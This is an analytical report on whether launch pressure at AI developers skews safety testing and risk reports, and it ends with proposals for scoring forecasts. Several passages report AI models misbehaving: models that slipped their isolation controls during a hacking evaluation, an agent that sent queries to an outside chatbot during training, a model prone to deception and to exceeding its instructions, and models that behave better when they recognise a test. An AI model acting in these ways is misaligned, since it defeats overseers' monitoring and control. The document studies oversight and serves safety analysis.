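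OpenAI has proposed stricter rules for training than it has for launches. Its safety-case guidelines of September 2026 would require another team member to write a dissent report on any flaws in the safety case, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

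Giving each reviewer a veto stops more flawed runs but also blocks more sound ones. Suppose three reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a serious flaw, independently of the others. Vetoes would stop a flawed run 87.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote would stop it half the time. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound run in ten, vetoes would block 27 percent of sound runs and majority votes about 3 percent. In practice the reviewers won't be independent, because they read the same documents, and two of the three lead research and may want the run to continue.

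The guidelines also make the leader of a training run directly responsible for its safety case, and they make safety part of performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company has since dismissed all three of them and that Wang had co-led its safety-case programme.

### Where a deadline can act

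A launch deadline can shorten testing more easily than earlier stages, because testing comes last. Suppose a plan allows six weeks for training and four for testing, and training takes three weeks longer than expected. If the launch date stays fixed, a 50 percent overrun in training removes 75 percent of the testing time. A team that had planned 1,000 attempts at a dangerous task might manage 250. Its chance of seeing, at least once, an ability that shows up in 0.5 percent of attempts would fall from 99.3 to 71 percent.

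A team facing a launch deadline can save time by testing less. It might drop the slow studies with human experts and keep the automated tests, or test an early version of the model while training continues. Either could be reasonable, but a report on an early version may not describe the model that customers get.

A deadline can also affect how people interpret a test result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds, and finds that xAI and Magic rely much more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most others. A numerical threshold leaves less to argue about the day before a launch, though the number chosen may be wrong. Applying OpenAI's top level for hacking ability, called Critical, requires more judgement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a Critical model can discover new security holes and work out how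 to attack "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human help. Two honest assessors could disagree about how many systems count as "many". The answer matters to researchers as well as product teams, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it.

Finally, the company can change the threshold. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This makes changes visible, but a company could still loosen a rule, launch a model and publish the change and its justification three weeks later. OpenAI also has two sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to particular regulations.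 OpenAI acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The definition that triggers a legal duty may therefore not be the one that decides a launch.

### Shortened tests and changed rules, 2024–2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its new tests for catastrophic risk into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

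The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's safety staff had nine days to test the model, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work. According to its sources, executives wanted to launch before Google's event, and an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The assessment OpenAI published that August rated persuasion a medium risk, a level at which its rules allowed release. If the accounts are right, OpenAI cut testing, and pressure from the race with Google explains this better than competition between teams, because Google's event set the date. The accounts don't show that anyone slanted the first report, though it would have been optimistic if it had left out how little checking the team had done.

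Anthropic disclosed a smaller lapse of its own in October 2024. It said it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and that in some tests it might have got slightly better performance from the model with standard techniques. It judged the risk to be minimal. The deadline in this case was for the testing rather than the launch. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, partly because it concluded that rushed elicitation could make the tests worse.

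In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers had days to test models when they had once had months. Its sources blamed competition with other companies. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI responded by pointing to automation. Some tests used earlier versions of models, which OpenAI said were basically identical to the versions it released. OpenAI may have cut testing, but race pressure again fits the sources' account better than internal budget competition does.

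Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. The company said it had tested the model before release and that the experimental label explained the delay. The delay is weak evidence about internal reporting, since executives may have had a full report that the public had not yet seen.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access who wanted to steal the model. Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied that standard. Anthropic published the change in its policy, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the launch prompted it. If the launch did prompt the change, the case would fit none of the four kinds of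 evidence, because nobody needed to slant or ignore a report once the rule had changed.

The same launch also suggests that deadlines don't always produce optimistic readings. Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, even though it hadn't established that it could.

### The warning emails at OpenAI

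Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could launch on time. According to the workers, in a fuller version of the article carried by Business Standard, OpenAI introduced no further security protocols in response. A summary published with the article says OpenAI replied in general terms that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

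If the account is accurate, the employees' warning reached the decision-makers and executives overruled it. The journalists saw the emails, so the evidence is stronger than memory alone. The emails would be evidence of optimistic risk reporting only if a later risk assessment had left out the employees' concern, and no such assessment has become public.

The launch date and the break-in are also less closely connected than the order of events suggests. During a hacking evaluation, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, 日本時事新聞 reports. A launch deadline couldn't have applied to that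 model directly, but a deadline could still have mattered if executives had postponed better monitoring for every test because one product was late.

OpenAI now monitors frontier models in nearly all settings, including every internal use in which a model has access to tools. That suggests the two employees had identified a real weakness. The new monitoring uses a lot of compute, and their request may have as well, so competition for chips could have played some part, but the executives reportedly cited time. It's unclear from their answer whether a rival's launch or the company's own product plans had set the schedule.

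### Pauses and a shelved model

Several decisions in the second half of 2026 put safety ahead of launch schedules. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking capabilities. The company was also rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Rewriting the rules just before a launch could either loosen or tighten a threshold.

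On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, which made it the first model at that level and meant that it needed stronger safeguards. The company released it within days. By September 11, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because customers were using so much of its capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The unfavourable finding was therefore reported and changed the safeguards, but it delayed the launch very little. Even if the capability report was honest, the safeguards may not have been good enough.

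The next pause began after OpenAI's own monitoring found a problem. On September 20, an agent working on a search task in training used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers, 日本時事新聞 reports. The pause may have cost less than usual, since a company with too few chips for its customers could use idle training chips to serve them, although OpenAI didn't give this as a reason.

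OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that safety concerns can override a launch deadline. The model was nearly finished, and the company had planned to release it in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that in tests, the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Researchers raised concerns, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

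The circumstances were unusual, though. OpenAI announced the decision on September 28, during the training pause. It was due to host its developer conference the next day, and its president was expected at the White House to discuss AI with other executives. A launch that went wrong that autumn would have been especially embarrassing. Jackson credits the company for what looked like a unilateral decision, but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether such a model is released.

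Anthropic followed on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is evidence that a developer will accept a commercial cost for safety. It is weaker evidence about risk reports, because Amodei cited the general pace of development, which can concern executives even if no assessor has brought them bad news about a particular model. A pause on general release also need not stop training or internal use.

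### Whether bad news needs a public incident

Unfavourable reports sometimes changed decisions before the summer of 2026. Besides Anthropic's extra protections for Opus 4, OpenAI in July 2025 delayed releasing a model for public download because it wanted more time for safety tests and to review high-risk areas. It released the model the following month. The board committee's two formal requests for a delay, which Zico Kolter described in court, also show that its members were willing to object.

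These earlier responses, such as adding safeguards to a model or delaying it by a few weeks, were much less disruptive than later ones, such as stopping the most advanced training or dropping a planned release. The publicly known cases in which OpenAI took the more disruptive steps all came after the break-in. Executives may have needed a public incident before they would act on the worst news, or the news itself may have been worse because the models had become more capable. An executive who released a mildly worrying model in 2025 and held back a deceptive one in 2026 could have been applying the same standard.

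OpenAI's monitoring offers the closest comparison because the issue was the same before and after the incident. Before it, employees reportedly asked for better monitoring and executives told them that the tests had to go ahead. Afterwards, the company extended monitoring to almost everything and accepted the extra compute. This suggests that the incident made a difference, but it is only one comparison, and the break-in gave executives new evidence as well as a public embarrassment. They may have thought the two worried employees were mistaken until models actually escaped.

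Companies have a reason to announce careful decisions, especially when they are under criticism, but an ignored warning usually becomes public only if an employee leaks it, so the number of known cases can't show how often executives act on warnings.

Pressure from rival labs explains more of the known cases than competition between teams does. OpenAI apparently chose GPT-4o's launch date because of a Google event, and the Financial Times' sources blamed pressure from rivals for the shorter tests of 2025. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September 2026, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, which makes sense if pausing alone would put OpenAI at a disadvantage. OpenAI has since called for international standards on when development should slow or stop. But pressure from rivals can't be overwhelming, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting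 for them to hold back their own models.

None of these cases shows a team shading a report to win chips or launch approval from another team. But journalists can spot a launch timed to beat Google much more easily than they can spot shading, which may be just a sentence deleted from a draft. OpenAI's dissent reports could help reveal shading, because they would give executives two risk estimates for the same training run. If the main estimate fell further below the dissenting one as a launch approached, and the gap grew most on teams that stood to lose resources from a delay, that would be evidence of internal competition.

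## What employees and former employees have reported

If someone cuts a sentence from a draft risk report, the people who worked on the draft may be the only ones who know. In 2026 several safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke publicly about their work. Most complained that their companies move too fast, and three said that colleagues had become afraid to speak. The two clearest allegations that someone suppressed or embellished results come from Meta, and neither concerns how dangerous a frontier model is.

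### Resignations over the pace of development

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, so he was better placed than most to notice a slanted report. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) covers his essay in The Atlantic explaining his resignation that October. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He argued that the company's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as the systems get stronger.

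After three and a half years, Robinson was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, according to Сизов (2026), in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*. The loss of reputation that discourages lying in Ozbas's model is a weak deterrent for people who write risk reports but expect to leave before the results come in. Robinson had also never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a rather sensational Chinese retelling of his essay. Without such colleagues, assessors may not know how often convincing safety arguments have failed in other industries.

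In the press accounts of his essay, Robinson doesn't accuse anyone of softening a report. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". That counts somewhat against deliberate slanting, since he oversaw twelve of the reports himself, but calling them misleading would also have meant criticising his own work. According to 新智元, he questioned whether current tests can show what a model really intends. If they can't, an honest report could still be too reassuring.

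OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, which supports the second claim but doesn't address Robinson's complaint about how the company works between such decisions.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic in September. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" and agreed to appear before the New York City Council (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). His main charge is that the companies are racing to build ever more powerful systems, not that anyone misdescribed them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agrees with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him"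 (Stan, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, 2026). Coxon's departure is poor evidence of optimistic reporting, because the chief executive already shared much of his view of the danger.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher who left Anthropic in February, wrote that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", Tech Brew (2026) reported. He may have meant launch dates, money or something else. Without an example, his letter isn't evidence for or against the idea that teams slant their reports.

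Axios published the broadest account in November 2026, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They described a split between ordinary researchers and executives over how fast to develop AI and whether humans can stay in control of it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Some accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. The concerns were mainly about unreleased models, which are usually more capable than the public ones.

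Twenty interviews are better evidence that such worries are widespread than one resignation is. But they aren't twenty independent observations, since several people may have described the same meeting or repeated what a colleague told them. The interviewees also disagreed, and some experts were convinced that humans can keep control even if AI becomes much more capable.

They also worry that models, which can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, may behave better during those tests. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had raised the problem publicly in September. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks but recognises three in four tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.5 percent, and running more of the same tests wouldn't correct the error. Now that researchers have described the problem publicly, a report that gave the 0.5 percent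 figure without a warning would be optimistic.

Amodei responded to such concerns by promising that Anthropic wouldn't speed up training or release until it was confident enough in its models' safety. Six days after the Axios article, the company paused general release of new advanced models. The pause was in line with what the researchers wanted, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the article may have had little influence on the decision.

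### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the time Robinson resigned. Korbak studied whether staff can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. He was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni tested models for unintended behaviour and worked on the same investigation.

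OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three dismissed employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. The three say these reasons were pretexts and that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. The company denies this, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

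Their own explanations are more specific. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He considered that communication his job. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and told the executive within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three deny leaking information to the press about a new model design that is harder to monitor.

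On October 8, Korbak and colleagues published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They write that the dismissals and the rumours that followed had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also write that staff could previously raise concerns and disagree openly, and that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If staff did speak openly before the dismissals and became afraid to afterwards, fear is unlikely to have distorted earlier risk reports much but could distort later ones. In the letter, they do not accuse anyone of slanting a report.

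Former employees can know about the fear among current staff only from what their old colleagues tell them. Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives about this, but no AI developer appears to have published a similar survey.

Fear can make a report more optimistic without anyone ordering a change. A fearful assessor may still report strong evidence of danger but decide that a vague doubt isn't worth the trouble. Outside evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. If employees aren't sure which conversations with METR are allowed, they will probably share less, and METR may miss problems that people inside the company know about.

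The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not ended that work, and in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. It is unknown whether employees still talk to METR as freely.

Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, since the researchers want to clear their names and OpenAI wants to justify a decision that attracted a lot of criticism. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, argued that the kind of information the three allegedly mishandled matters a great deal. Giving METR records it needed for its investigation would be very different from sharing an unrelated product secret. The messages and the written policy at the time could probably settle much of the dispute, but neither side appears to have published them.

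### Suppressed and selected results at Meta

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers who had studied harm to children in virtual reality, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed such research. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother on Meta's platform. Sattizahn said his manager then had the researchers delete the recording and their written record of the claim. The Washington Post reported that documents given to Congress showed Meta's lawyers advising researchers on how to handle sensitive findings, for example by avoiding terms such as "illegal" and "not compliant".

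Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. It also said privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. This could explain why someone deleted the recording, but it is a weaker explanation for leaving the finding out of a report, because researchers can describe what they learned without identifying a child.

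Of these accounts, Sattizahn and Savage's comes closest to an allegation of optimistic risk reporting, and documents support it. But the apparent motive was to protect Meta from lawsuits and regulators after an earlier employee, Frances Haugen, leaked its research in 2021. That pressure applied to the whole company, so the case provides little evidence about competition between teams.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the benchmark results for Llama 4, which Meta had released in April 2025, "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun worked in Meta's research organisation, not on the product team that built Llama 4, so he may not have seen the choices being made. He had also left to found a company with a different approach to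 AI, which gave him a reason to be critical.

Part of his account has independent support. When Llama 4 came out, the operators of Chatbot Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version ranked there was customised to appeal to human voters. Meta had labelled that version experimental. It denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions.

Choosing a different version of a model for each test can mislead readers even if every score is real. Suppose one version scores 80 on conversation and 60 on mathematics, while another scores 65 and 75. A table showing 80 and 75 would describe a model that doesn't exist. A developer could do the same with safety results by taking the refusal rate from a cautious version and the usefulness score from a permissive one.

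LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the group. That is the reputational penalty Ozbas describes, and it came quickly because anyone could download Llama 4 and see that it didn't perform as advertised.

### Weighing the accounts

Together with Jan Leike's complaint about compute and the warning emails at OpenAI, there are nine accounts. Grouped by their main complaint, they look like this:

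| Main complaint | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The company moves too fast | Robinson, Coxon, people interviewed by Axios |
| Executives ignored a warning | Two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives |
| A safety team got too few resources | Leike |
| Staff are afraid to speak | Korbak, Wang and Balesni |
| Unspecified pressure | Sharma |
| Someone suppressed or slanted results | Sattizahn and Savage, LeCun |

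None of the seven accounts about OpenAI and Anthropic alleges that someone slanted a risk report. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a slanted report is to become public. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that a company has slanted a report at 50 percent. If a slanted report had an 80 percent chance of becoming public, hearing no allegation should lower that estimate to about 17 percent. If it had only a 20 percent chance, the estimate should fall only to about 44 percent. The 20 percent figure seems more realistic, because few people see both the draft and the final version of a report, and those who do may have slanted it themselves.

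People who resign in protest are an unrepresentative sample of staff. Suppose 50 of a company's 100 assessors are seriously worried about its models, and in one year 40 percent of the worried assessors leave but only 10 percent of the others do. Then 80 percent of the 25 who leave are worried, compared with 40 percent of the 75 who stay. The public hears from a group that is more worried than the original staff, while executives hear from one that is less worried. Departures can therefore make a company's risk reports more optimistic even if nobody changes their mind.

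Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. The Decoder's article *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Sam Altman explained the loss of safety researchers by saying his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. But many people with serious concerns stay. Evan Hubinger, who thinks there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, still leads alignment research at Anthropic.

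Former employees' financial interests can also raise doubts about their accounts. 爱范儿 reports that after Robinson's essay, some online commenters wanted anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Disclosure would be useful, but someone who has made a fortune can still be telling the truth, and a former employee who still owns shares may lose money by criticising the company.

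When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he gave up equity that made up 85 percent of his family's net worth so that he wouldn't have to sign a promise not to criticise the company, according to *OpenAI exodus*. Giving up that much is good evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right, since sincere people can misjudge a risk.

Kokotajlo still had to keep the company's secrets, and confidentiality explains much of the vagueness in these accounts. An assessor may be free to say a launch was rushed but not to name the test the team skipped. In 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for more freedom to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that people already worried about AI would see the letter as confirmation, while sceptics would see another warning without compelling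 evidence.

Documents are the best way to avoid these problems, because they don't depend on a former employee's motives or memory. The warning emails at OpenAI therefore carry more weight than most of the accounts. The most useful documents for showing that someone slanted a risk report would be its successive drafts and the full list of tests the team ran.

### Whether warnings serve the company

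Some people suspect the opposite, that companies and their staff exaggerate the danger of AI because it benefits them. Warnings can make a product sound powerful, or encourage regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with. Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI safety teams departure is a fire alarm* responds that people out to enrich themselves wouldn't quit well-paid jobs and risk their equity. This is a reasonable defence of the employees who left, but it doesn't apply to executives who keep their jobs and shares.

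In October 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote a letter to Amodei accusing him of an "alarmist approach". He asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Amodei had put the chance of AI going very badly at 25 percent. According to Stan, Moreno also wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion.

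Moreno's objection is almost the reverse of the usual suspicion, because frightening investors seems a bad way to sell shares. At that valuation, a warning that lowered the price by 1 percent would cost shareholders $20 billion. But investors might take the warning as a sign of how powerful the technology is. Companies selling shares in the United States also have a legal reason to disclose serious risks, since investors can sue over omissions.

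A company can exaggerate the danger of AI in general, which may help it win influence or regulation, and still understate the risk of the model it is about to release, which helps it win customers. Amodei's public warnings are therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's risk reports on particular models are accurate.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, the frontier AI law in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for disclosing information, or use a contract to stop them from disclosing it, if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's rules on frontier AI. A catastrophic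 risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

A complaint about an optimistic risk report could qualify in several ways, even though such reports aren't on that list. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. An assessor who reported that the company had published only the tests a safeguard passed would probably be protected, because the published statement is misleading. So would an assessor who reported that the team had knowingly not elicited a model's full abilities when the framework required it.

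If the report stays inside the company and affects only how executives divide compute, the complaint is much less likely to qualify. The assessor would then have to argue that the slanted report created a specific and substantial danger. SB 53 also exempts misleading statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would often cover sincere optimism and might also cover the selection effect.

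Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. SB 53 covers disclosures to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The employees who emailed OpenAI's executives would probably be covered if assessing or managing such risks was part of their job. The law doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so it wouldn't protect a current employee who published an essay like Robinson's.

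Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to officers and directors at least quarterly. This could let an assessor's doubts reach officers and directors even if the assessor's manager wants to launch. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. A company could still give a vague reason, such as mishandling information, but it would have to support that reason in court.

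Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, including a product engineer who notices missing test results, but only if they reasonably believe someone has broken the law. Federal securities law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Since Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, this law could cover a complaint that the company misled investors about its safeguards. The European Union has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former workers, since August 2026.

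The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in 2025, would go further by protecting employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no other law forbids the conduct. An assessor would then not need to find a false public statement before complaining that executives had relied on a report they knew was too optimistic.

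A proposal by New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin would give whistleblowers part of any fine or penalty recovered from an AI company after they reported a violation, according to The Straits Times. The money would make it easier to give up a well-paid job. But whistleblowers would be paid only if the company was penalized, so an assessor who reported an overly optimistic risk estimate made in good faith would probably get nothing.

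## Rewarding accurate risk reports

Whistleblower laws protect assessors who object to a misleading risk report after it is written. A company could also reward assessors for accuracy from the start by tying bonuses, staff or compute to how closely their forecasts match what happens later. This works only if the outcome is known soon enough to score the forecast, and if the team can't bring about the outcome it forecast.

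### Paying for good forecasts

Soviet factory managers used to understate what they could produce so that planners would set them easier targets. Under a reform that began in 1971, managers could choose their own targets and received larger bonuses for more ambitious ones. In *The new Soviet incentive model*, Weitzman (1976) works out how a manager should respond.

The scheme could work like this for an AI safeguard. Before outsiders attack it, the team forecasts how many attacks it will block. The company pays the team 2 for each attack in the forecast, adds 1 for each attack blocked beyond the forecast, and deducts 4 for each attack by which the safeguard falls short. If it blocks 100 attacks, the team earns the following:

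| Forecast | Calculation | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 180 + 10 | 190 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 110 | 220 − 40 | 180 |

A team that knew the outcome would forecast it exactly. A team that is unsure has to ask whether to raise its forecast by one more attack. If the safeguard meets the higher forecast, the team earns 2 for that attack instead of 1, a gain of 1. If the safeguard falls short, the team earns 2 but pays 4, a loss of 2. With q as the chance of falling short, raising the forecast is worthwhile as long as

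(1 − q) × 1 > q × 2

which is true until q reaches one third. The best forecast is therefore the one with a one-third chance of falling short. In general, that chance is (β − α)/(γ − α), where β is the payment per unit forecast, α the payment per unit above the forecast and γ the deduction per unit below it.

Suppose the team thinks every number of blocked attacks from 70 to 130 is equally likely. It will forecast 90, and executives who know the formula can read that as a cautious figure. They can make the forecast more cautious by raising the deduction. If it were 11 instead of 4, the team would accept only a one-in-ten chance of falling short and would forecast 76. Weitzman recommends setting the deduction according to how much harm a shortfall would do, which would be a lot for a safeguard against serious misuse. He saw no sign that Soviet planners had worked out what their rates should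 be.

The scheme fails if the team gains enough from a high forecast in other ways. Suppose each extra blocked attack in the forecast also improves the chance of launch approval, and that this is worth 1 to the team. Raising the forecast by one attack then either gains the team 2 or loses it only 1, so the team will raise its forecast to 110, which has a two-thirds chance of being too high. If the benefit is worth more than 2, the deduction never outweighs it, and the team will forecast that the safeguard blocks everything. An accuracy bonus therefore needs to be large compared with what the team gains from a launch, unless the company also separates assessors' pay from launches.

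Teams can also change the outcome. In Weitzman's model, a manager who is about to miss a target works harder whenever the penalty would be worse than the extra effort. A safety team in that position might fix real weaknesses, or it might tune the safeguard to the attacks it expects the outsiders to use. If executives raise their expectations after a good result, the team also has a reason not to do too well. The Soviet reform reduced this problem by fixing the rates for five years, but AI developers rarely plan that far ahead.

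The scheme also pays a team with an easy safeguard more than one with a hard safeguard, even if both forecast equally well. Executives may want to even out the bonuses, but if they do so systematically, they change what the scheme rewards. In *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, Miller and Murrell find a similar conflict in theory, where planners who also care about how incomes are distributed among managers can no longer find a best bonus formula.

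### Scoring probabilities

A risk report often gives a probability, not a number of attacks. Statisticians score probabilities with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. One such rule charges a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If an assessor believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected penalty is

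q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the assessor does best by making the first term zero, which means reporting q.

This works well for events that happen fairly often, but rare disasters provide very little to score. If the true risk of an accident is 1 in 100 per launch, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 independent launches will pass without one. An assessor who claimed the risk was 1 in 1,000 may never be contradicted. It would take about 300 launches, or 25 years at one a month, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one accident.

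An assessor who understates risk scores better until an accident happens. The logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, charges a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose the true risk of an accident is 1 in 100 per launch. After a safe launch, the penalty is about 0.010 for an honest assessor who said 1 in 100 and about 0.001 for an optimist who said 1 in 1,000. After an accident, the penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. The honest assessor does better on average, but there is a 90 percent chance that ten launches will pass without an accident, leaving the optimist ahead. A company that gave extra compute to whichever team had the best record would therefore usually reward the team that understated the risk. The rule encourages honesty only if assessors care about their average score rather than beating their colleagues, and expect to stay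 long enough for the average to matter. A severe enough accident might also end the company before it could settle any bonuses.

Checking forecasts only after something goes wrong has the opposite effect, because "always predicting a calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", according to a passage quoted in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021). *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that a proper rule stops being proper if the evaluator multiplies the score by a weight that depends on the outcome, such as 1 for disasters and 0 for everything else. The 2021 paper offers rules that emphasise extreme values without this flaw, but they still need some extreme values to score. An AI developer should therefore also score the reports on uneventful launches, even though each one reveals little.

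### Outcomes that arrive sooner

A company can collect more forecasts to score by asking about smaller failures. For example, an assessor might forecast how many serious ways around a safeguard outsiders will find within 30 days of launch. A few launches would be enough to identify a team that always forecasts one when outsiders find six.

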